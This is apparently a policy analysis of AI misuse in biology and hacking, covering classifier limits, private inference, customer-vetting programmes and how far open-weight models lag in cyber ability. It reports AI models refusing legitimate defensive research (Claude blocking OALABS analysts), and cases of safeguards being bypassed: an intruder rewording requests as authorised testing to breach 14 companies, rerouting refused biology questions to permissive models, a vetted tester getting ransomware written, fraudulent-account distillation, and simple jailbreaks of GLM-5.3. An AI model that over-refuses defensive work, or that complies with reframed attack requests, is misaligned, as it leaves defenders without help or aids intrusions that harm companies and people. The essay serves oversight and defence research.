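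One platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell. It disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that kept no data, so the content was hidden. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other affected labs and governments. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. The platform's customers may have meant no harm, but it otherwise closely resembled a dark inference provider that uses a mainstream lab for everything the lab's models will answer.

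In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher did all of the planning with two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these two gave mostly clerical help. If that is right, the classifiers achieved much of the purpose of restricting access to the stronger models, while other biologists could still use them.

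The controls achieved less in the remaining three cases. A customer of a reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two researchers working on toxins also met little resistance, because their work could equally have led to medicines and Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons.

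Anthropic does not accuse any of these scientists of intending harm. It concludes that a classifier can't separate good from bad uses of advanced biology by content alone, and that it can safely offer such abilities only to customers it has vetted, and only if it retains enough data to spot misuse.

### Ten flags in a thousand sessions

The same problem is worse in hacking, where attackers and defenders do nearly identical work. The best-documented failure involves the intruder in Uren's account, who broke into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* is the original investigation. The intruder ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner copied his files before cleaning up and gave them to OALABS, so the researchers could read his prompts, the models' reasoning and every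 policy warning he received.

The attacker received ten warnings in more than 1,000 sessions, nine from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from OpenAI's Codex. He presented his requests as authorised security testing, and when a model objected, he reworded them and continued. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of the warnings came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. Claude still eventually ranked the victims by how much they might pay. The logs don't show whether he collected any money.

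Other attackers seem to get past the safeguards just as easily. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examines prompt logs that attackers left exposed on their machines. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), based on the same study, says the attackers easily bypassed the models' guardrails. The sample favours careless attackers, but safeguards ought to stop those attackers first.

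OALABS argues against making models refuse more requests. Claude repeatedly blocked its researchers while they were building a tool to analyse the intruder's logs. Uren thinks the case shows that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing the user's intent. That seems right for a single request, since a professional tester and a criminal may both ask for a way into the same server, and the model has no access to the contract that authorises the tester.

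A provider that looks at the whole account has more evidence to judge by. Authorised testers do not normally ask how much money they could extort with a client's stolen data, and few attack 14 unrelated companies from someone else's server. The Claude installation had also belonged to a web developer, who was still using it. A sudden change from building websites to breaking into companies' systems should be noticeable, although a developer who starts testing a site's security could produce a similar pattern at first.

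Anthropic or OpenAI may have noticed. The logs came from the server, so they show the warnings the intruder saw but not any later review inside the companies. The models he used were also a generation old by the time OALABS published, and they lacked the classifiers that Anthropic later added to Fable. The case is strong evidence against relying on refusals but much weaker evidence against monitoring accounts.

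### When the provider cannot read the prompts

Providers can only monitor accounts if they can read what customers send, and a growing number of services promise that they can't read it. Normally a provider's servers decrypt a prompt before the model processes it, so the provider can filter and store the text. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an alternative in which the prompt stays encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment, where only the code running inside can read it. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies this code. The customer's software can compare the certificate with the published code before it sends anything, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the provider's promise that it keeps no logs.

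This removes two of the controls almost entirely, because staff can't read prompts to review them and have no stored text to search when a new kind of attack is discovered. The provider can still impose limits and bans, since it knows which account is paying and how many requests it sends. It could also run a classifier inside the protected environment to block requests without showing them to anyone. But nobody could then check whether the classifier had flagged a request correctly, and the base-rate illustration suggests that most flags would be wrong.

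Private inference is still a small business. Miller estimates that its providers handle at most 0.5 percent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through the routing company OpenRouter each day. It may grow, since OpenAI said in November that it was testing the technique and Anthropic has published a white paper on it. However, Anthropic also has a rule of keeping all Mythos-class traffic for 30 days, which makes that traffic less private.

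The protection is also less complete in practice than in design. Intruders broke into a server at Phala, which sells only private inference, while the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the safeguards. In November, an attacker exploited flaws in the model-serving software at NEAR AI, another such provider, to run malicious code.

These private providers are lawful companies, and many of their customers, such as a law firm with confidential files, have good reasons to want privacy. But the test of indifference for dark inference providers is hard to apply to them, because they deliberately make themselves unable to read prompts, even if they do so to protect customers' privacy. Whether a private provider is indifferent to attackers then depends on how it uses its remaining controls: whether it runs a classifier inside the protected environment, finds out who its customers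 are, and closes an account when a victim complains.

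## Customer vetting at model providers and cloud companies

Customer vetting, also called know-your-customer or KYC, means checking who a customer is and what they do, either before granting access or while it lasts. A provider that can't read its customers' prompts can still find out who they are. Vetting is useful even to a provider that reads every prompt, because authorised testers and criminals often send the same requests.

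### Three places to check a customer

Three kinds of company can vet their customers: labs that offer closed models, companies that host open-weight models, and cloud companies that rent out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. Each learns different things about a customer and could cut off different dark inference providers.

| Who does the vetting | Usual checks | What it can see afterwards | Dark supply within reach |
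|---|---|---|---|
| Lab selling its own model | Account, payment and country; identity papers for some uses | Prompts and answers, for as long as it keeps them | Resold or stolen access to that model |
| Host of open-weight models | Account and payment | Prompts, answers and the customer's choice of model | Sellers who rent an open-weight model and put their own name on it |
| Cloud company renting GPUs | Account and payment; sometimes who owns the customer | Machines, hours and traffic, but not normally prompts | Hidden hosting and private use, if the machines are rented |

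Vetting at any of these points doesn't help with hijacked servers, because the customer on record is the server's honest owner. It also misses operators who have bought their own hardware.

Model providers and cloud companies run light checks on ordinary accounts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer for governing AI at the inference stage. All four tie requests to an account and can trace them, but Ansari says this is "not full regulatory KYC". OpenAI raises API customers' limits as they spend more, in steps from $5 to $1,000. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but some customers can opt out.

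Hosts of open-weight models get less attention than labs, but some dark sellers depend on them. Kriminal's code, for example, listed OpenRouter as a supplier. If hosts turned such sellers away, the sellers would have to rent GPUs and run the models themselves, which takes more money and skill.

### Verified access as it stands

The most thorough vetting applies to customers who want abilities that a lab blocks for everyone else. OpenAI began piloting its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). In April it added tiers with stricter checks and stronger abilities. Only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at that time (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

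Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Individuals can now apply for Mythos, which a few dozen chosen organisations had in the spring. OpenAI's scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
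| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research |

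An individual applying to Anthropic needs a paid plan, a physical government photo ID, and a phone for the live selfie that the check may include. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days.

Applicants for Red Team Access must show that they do security testing. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also provide a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The target for a decision is two weeks,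 but demand has made the wait longer. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

Some requirements protect the account after approval. Defense Access customers must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use long-lived keys. Rules like these would have cut short the hacktivist's use of stolen keys and the contractors' access to Mythos Preview.

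OpenAI asks individuals for a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because the user could copy it. Once approved, a customer still has to switch Daybreak on before the model refuses fewer requests.

A customer's access depends on the model as well as the tier. OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol for Blue customers, but it does so on its newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red customers. Red organisations can also use the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber, but its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. So an independent researcher can get Anthropic's strongest hacking model with some of its blocks lifted, but normally can't get the equivalent from OpenAI.

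OpenAI and Anthropic both try to stop approved customers from becoming resellers. OpenAI forbids them to resell access or pass on other people's requests. Anthropic lets an approved security firm use Claude on a client's behalf if the firm gets separate permission, its staff review the results, and the client never prompts the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. A dishonest firm could ignore these rules, but a service relaying strangers' requests should look different from a team of 75 named testers.

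Vetting is meant to work alongside monitoring, and Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data. It restricts the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety flags. But organisations already exempt from data retention can use the programme without it, and for those customers Anthropic relies more heavily on vetting.

The checks have sometimes been weak. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes joining Anthropic's programme in April. Approval took a few days, and Helton thought the process "wasn't exactly robust". The approval excluded ransomware, yet Claude wrote some when Helton asked. This was one tester using Opus 4.7 under the old single-tier programme, so it is weak evidence about the current checks, but it shows that approval for some dangerous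 work can loosen the limits on other dangerous work. OpenAI also found a fault in its verification process and withdrew access from the individual accounts affected.

### How far the banking model carries over

Bank rules are the usual template for vetting AI customers. A bank confirms a customer's identity before opening an account, establishes what normal activity looks like so it can spot unusual activity, and checks risky customers more closely. Moody's *KYC in context* traces these duties to the Financial Action Task Force, the international body whose recommendations most national rules follow.

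Helton matches each part of banks' customer vetting to Anthropic's programme. Both check customers' identities, Anthropic's automatic blocks pick out abnormal behaviour, and offensive security work gets extra scrutiny. Helton adds that American banks could not escape liability through wilful blindness, a standard close to the test of indifference for dark inference providers.

The comparison works well for a testing firm that signs up for a year and uses the model for one kind of work, but badly for ordinary API use. Ansari notes that vetting schemes for computing power are designed for large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas inference consists of a huge number of small requests, often written by programs. Anthropic's highest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute. A customer may spend a few dollars and never return, in which case a careful identity check costs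 more than the sale is worth.

Normal activity is also hard to define. A coding agent may fix a website in the morning and test its security in the afternoon because its owner gave it a new task. Many requests come from apps that pass on what their users type, so the provider may know the app's developer well but know nothing about the person making the request. Banks have a similar problem when they receive payments from other banks, but they can require each other to collect names, whereas a small app developer may not know its users' names either.

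American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but prompts have no comparable threshold, and a short one may be more dangerous than a long one. Asking customers to explain their requests may not help much either. Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that honest customers would explain themselves fully and criminals would lie, so vetting would sort customers more by how candid they are than by whether they are criminals.

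Cato, a libertarian think tank, argues that the banking model performs poorly even for banks. It cites one year in which American bank reporting cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority, or roughly one per 100,000 reports. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it counts only one agency's investigations and leaves out any criminals the rules deterred. Over-reporting is still a real risk for AI, because a provider that faced penalties for missing an attacker would have good reason to report every borderline customer.

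Verified access avoids much of this problem by vetting only people who request access to a dangerous capability. Everyone else still gets the ordinary model, which blocks dangerous requests, and goes through only a light account check. Cato accepts vetting in a similar case, when a lab gives selected partners early access to its most capable systems.

### Proposals and law

Early proposals focused on training. In 2023, AI policy researchers Egan and Heim argued that the US government should require companies that provide computing power to vet customers doing advanced AI development. According to Ansari, they reasoned that access to cloud computing is a chokepoint, as access to banks is for money launderers. At the time, a dangerous model seemed to require a large and visible training run. However, a dark provider can use an open-weight model that someone else has already trained.

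In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American companies renting out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers (Justia, 2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, explained that the requirement would extend to foreign resellers of American cloud services. The rule would also have let the government restrict access for foreigners who used these services for malicious hacking.

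The Commerce Department's proposed rule on identifying cloud customers is the closest the United States has come to a vetting requirement that would affect hidden hosting, because it covered rented machines of any size. It would not have covered American customers or foreign cloud companies that don't resell American services. The rule seems to have stalled. Consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed its status as "processing consultation" in 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* also lists it as proposed but not enacted.

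The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres includes a vetting duty. It requires a licence when advanced chips will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran and other restricted countries. Chip suppliers have to ask foreign data centres whether they serve such companies. If a data centre won't or can't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary unless the supplier resolves the doubt, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers are also expected to keep records of the checks data centres run on their own customers.

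The presumption is clever because it discourages companies from staying ignorant. A similar presumption could apply to a host that keeps no records of its customers. But this rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting chips that they can't buy. Its threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An operator could run a large open-weight model for attackers on a small fraction of that number.

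The rule may also face a legal challenge. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its powers but hasn't passed Congress. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the bureau has authority for everything in the rule. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027.

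The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. Ansari finds that this threshold does not cover inference, so it creates no duty for a company that only hosts the model to vet its users. A smaller model can also become more capable during inference by making many attempts at a problem or reasoning for longer, and this computation does not count towards the threshold.

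Some counter-terrorism specialists want to impose duties along a published model's supply chain, on the sites that distribute it, the companies that supply the machines and the inference providers. Inference providers would make proportionate checks on customers who run models without safeguards on a large scale. This trigger is sensible because it exempts the many customers who use a standard model for ordinary work. It also suits hosts that choose which models to offer, since they know which ones no longer refuse harmful requests.

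Customer vetting is harder to apply when customers upload their own models. They can rename the file, so the host would have to test the model to learn whether it still refuses any requests. A company that only rents out GPUs may never see the file. Many people also have lawful uses for uncensored models, so the host would still need to ask what the customer was using the model for.

Ansari gives the most systematic assessment of whether such controls could work, covering 20 mechanisms that include account tracing, output filters and rate limits. The paper finds that major providers already sell the technical basis for 15 of them. It rates 13 as adequate against a user with few resources, but only three as adequate against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that deploys the model itself, it rates none as adequate and 17 as inadequate.

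These ratings are one researcher's judgements, based largely on companies' documents, and were not tested by attacking real systems. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 for technical readiness and gave five of them the same rating. The reason for the failures is still convincing, because a deployer with its own machines doesn't depend on a platform's controls. A hidden host doesn't either, so a legal duty to vet customers would affect it only if somebody could find it and enforce the duty.

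### Fake accounts and resellers

The best evidence that attackers can defeat account checks comes from companies that wanted to copy a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Of the more than 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

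Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. The resellers ran large networks of accounts, spread across Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would be normal for a busy programmer.

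Anthropic competes with these labs and used the report to argue for chip controls. The three labs had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. But the claim that outsiders got past the restrictions has some support. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's own restrictions.

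The case shows that light checks fail against a well-funded reseller, but that linking accounts can help. Anthropic linked the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and traced some to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. Anthropic then tightened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most.

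This evidence bears only indirectly on verified access, because Anthropic had not approved the 24,000 accounts for hacking work, and it would be hard to invent thousands of testing firms with registered businesses and certified staff. But the copying labs needed that many accounts because they wanted millions of answers, while an attacker who wants one working exploit may need only one approved account.

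The lower tiers are probably the weakest point, because sellers of verified accounts already supply photo IDs and selfies, using the harvested documents and face videos that SOCRadar described. OpenAI's physical key makes an account harder to share among many buyers, but it wouldn't stop a person who verified honestly and then took a criminal job. Vetting can make each false identity more expensive and give investigators a name to start from, but the provider still has to monitor what the account does.

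### Privacy and exclusion

Vetting also creates records that someone could steal. The Cato Institute warns that a lab's logs would be a searchable record of which firms are probing which systems and where those systems are weak. A thief or dishonest employee could use the logs to choose targets. Cato also expects some researchers and journalists to stop asking about exploits, or to switch to foreign and open-weight models, if they know a company is keeping their questions for possible government review.

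Limiting what the provider keeps would address part of this. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but the option isn't generally available yet. Full exemptions from retention protect privacy better but make misuse harder to investigate. A narrow scheme is easier to defend than a law requiring every AI customer to hand over identity documents, because its customers have chosen to give up some privacy for an ability they want. Cato's warning applies more strongly to such a law.

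Independent researchers complain that both companies reserve their higher tiers for organisations, although OpenAI occasionally makes exceptions. A consultant who works alone can't provide the two certified testers Anthropic asks for, however good their record. Lone researchers find many serious flaws, and they sometimes need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. They can use Anthropic's Defense Access to check vulnerabilities, but they need the tier above to develop exploits.

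An applicant's location also matters. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An October version of Anthropic's rules listed reasons why an organisation might not qualify, including its legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert its access or force it to share that access. Anthropic also takes more care with firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence services or the police. These concerns are reasonable, but acting on them most affects defenders in countries with weak courts or intrusive governments. A paid plan, professional certificates and a hardware key also cost more relative to income in poor countries.

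Anthropic accepts several kinds of evidence, which helps, and applicants who fail can try again after seven days. Labs could also accept an individual's record of responsibly reporting flaws, or a reference from a national cyber agency. Rejected applicants can still use the ordinary model or, if they have the hardware and staff, an open-weight one, as Hugging Face did.

### Who decides, and where customers go

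The Stimson Center's objection that restriction concentrates power also applies to verified access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification. The US government takes part in reviews for Anthropic's highest tier, so a foreign electricity company may need US approval as well as Anthropic's.

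The labs have a commercial interest as well. OpenAI sells security tools under the Daybreak name and decides, through a separate partner programme, which other firms may build products on the same models. Cato argues that compliance costs fall hardest on start-ups and could protect the largest AI companies from competition. Relying more on outside credentials, as Anthropic does for testing firms, would leave less to a lab's own judgement. An independent appeal would also help, especially when an organisation loses access during an incident.

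Customers who dislike the checks, or can't pass them, may go to a provider with fewer. This has already happened with computing power. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought more of the chips, and Chinese companies rented time on them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this appeared to be lawful under the rules as then enforced. An October 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" based in China but didn't expressly cover renting, though the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says the rule covered it all along.

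The United States took about three years to respond clearly, but the November rule reaches those data centres because their operators want American chips, and chip suppliers have to ask about the data centres' customers. The same pressure could make large foreign cloud companies vet the people who rent GPUs to host models. It would be much weaker against a small operator that already has its chips.

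## How far behind the frontier open models are, and what a delay buys

A hidden host's service can be only as capable as its best open-weight model. Frontier lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The argument for restriction works only if this lag is long enough for defenders to use, while Saxe, who argues for wide access, assumes it is only a few months. In most measurements from 2026, the lag for hacking is four to seven months.

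### Short tasks and long attacks

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models, V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, with older closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and attacking websites. The easiest 18 needed only a general technical background, and the hardest 8 would normally require someone with at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task.

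At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulated an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

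AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. But a model needs both the hacking skills and the ability to follow a long plan to carry out a whole intrusion, so the longer lag is probably the better estimate for attackers who want to use one that way.

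The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost 28 cents compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures show what the work might cost, but a dark provider would set its own prices for criminal customers.

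Low prices let an attacker retry, but that only helps if the model sometimes succeeds. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If each attempt independently had a 10 percent chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, though, and a real company might notice the attacker long before the 22nd attempt.

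On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, the test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The score gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

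The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but produced no verified solutions to a harder set of vulnerability research problems.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August and narrowed the gap in exploit writing. Anthropic gave it 410 attempts at ExploitBench, and it built a complete exploit in 50, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six in 410 could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview dates from April, so on this test an open-weight model caught up in about four months.

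*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. This matters more to someone using Z.ai's own service than to a hidden host, which can remove the refusals anyway.

Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with different scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The research group Epoch AI combines several hacking tests into one index. GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had scored six to seven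 months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Who measured | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests combined | About 4 months |
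| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects combined | About 6 months |
| US government, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, in Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking tests combined | 6 to 7 months |

Closed models have since improved. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on an AISI test, published in December, that used a simulated network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, nobody was defending the network, and a router mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones only that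 spring, and a hidden host running GLM-5.3 now competes with considerably stronger closed models.

Most of these comparisons test closed models without the outer safeguards that apply to public users. At its launch, Fable 5 passed hacking requests to Opus 4.8, which did much worse than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. An attacker with GLM-5.3 may therefore already have a model that is better at writing exploits than what an ordinary paying Anthropic customer had in June.

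### Why one test shows parity and another a gap

Some tests are too easy to separate the models. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. Their scores were 91.4 and 92.9 on graduate-level science questions, and 21.4 and 57.2 on ExploitBench. The models look about equal on the first two tests because both are near the maximum score, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher. Hacking tests can also become too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks of one type.

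Tests with similar names can also measure different skills. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on ExploitBench (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and ExploitBench tests whether it can turn a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, so a model can match the frontier for a software company's purposes and still lag behind it for a criminal who needs working attacks.

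A model may also answer correctly from memory. The Straits Times reports that in separate tests GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code it had memorized, after Irregular had told it not to, instead of working out the answers. Publicly known flaws and their fixes are widely available online, so any developer can collect them for training. A model is less likely to have memorized the answers to a private test. GLM-5.2 did relatively badly on one, CAISI's unpublished programming test, where it scored 41.7 percent against 60.7 percent for Opus 4.8. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

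A model's measured hacking ability also depends on its token budget. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this time was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. An attacker willing to use five times as many tokens gets noticeably better results from any model.

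Lyptus put open-weight models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, using 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. It also found that the length of task the best models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag therefore happens to equal one doubling, which means open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long. In general, closed models can handle tasks 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) times as long as open-weight models can. In February, AISI estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, though it used a stricter standard of 80 percent reliability. At that pace, closed models could handle tasks 1.8 times as long with a four-month lag, and 2.8 times as long with a seven-month lag. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger difference in what the models can do.

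### What six months is worth

A lag protects people only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose defenders get immediate access to a new closed model that can find a set of flaws, and an open-weight model that can find the same flaws arrives t months later. If defenders fix a constant proportion of the remaining flaws each month, and half are fixed after h months, the share fixed by the time the open-weight model arrives is 1 − 2^(−t/h).

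With a six-month lag, defenders who fix half of the remaining flaws every three months will have fixed 75 percent of the flaws by the time the open-weight model catches up. If they take twelve months to fix half, they will have fixed 29 percent by then. These repair speeds are hypothetical, but the other lags in the table come from the measurements above.

| Lag | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 12 months |
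|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60% | 21% |
| 6 months | 75% | 29% |
| 7 months | 80% | 33% |

The share changes much more across the table than down it. It depends only on the lag divided by the half-life, so fixing flaws twice as fast has the same effect as keeping attackers out for twice as long. A government that can't lengthen the lag could still pay for faster patching.

In some ways, the illustration overstates the benefit of restricting access. It assumes every defender has the model from the first day, but Glasswing gave it only to selected organisations. If those organisations are responsible for fixing half of the flaws and nobody else makes progress, the 75 percent falls to 37.5 percent. The illustration also counts all flaws equally, although an attacker needs only a few good ones.

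Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and say this gave defenders a head start before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. That is a lot for a few months' work, but it counts flaws found, and a flaw is closed only when somebody has written a fix and users have installed it. Nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, so the count can't be turned into a percentage like those in the table.

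Fixes are slow to reach users even in favourable cases. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined fixes for Firefox, which downloads its updates automatically, and found that they took a median of 19 days to reach a release. Businesses typically take many weeks or months to deal with vulnerabilities in their own software.

Those delays are dangerous because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after a fix appeared in the public code but before it reached users. The model succeeded for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and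 the fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost more than $100,000 because the team first had to build and test a realistic setup.

All the attacks on the most recent versions relied on both the published fixes and a second flaw that nobody had made public. The team reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. A similar effort against Chrome used about $100,000 of computing and failed. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot planned to publish in early November, might be such a model.

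The team presented its requests as a security exercise, and no inference provider, including Z.ai itself, refused them. An attacker repeating the experiment would have needed a dark provider only to avoid leaving a record.

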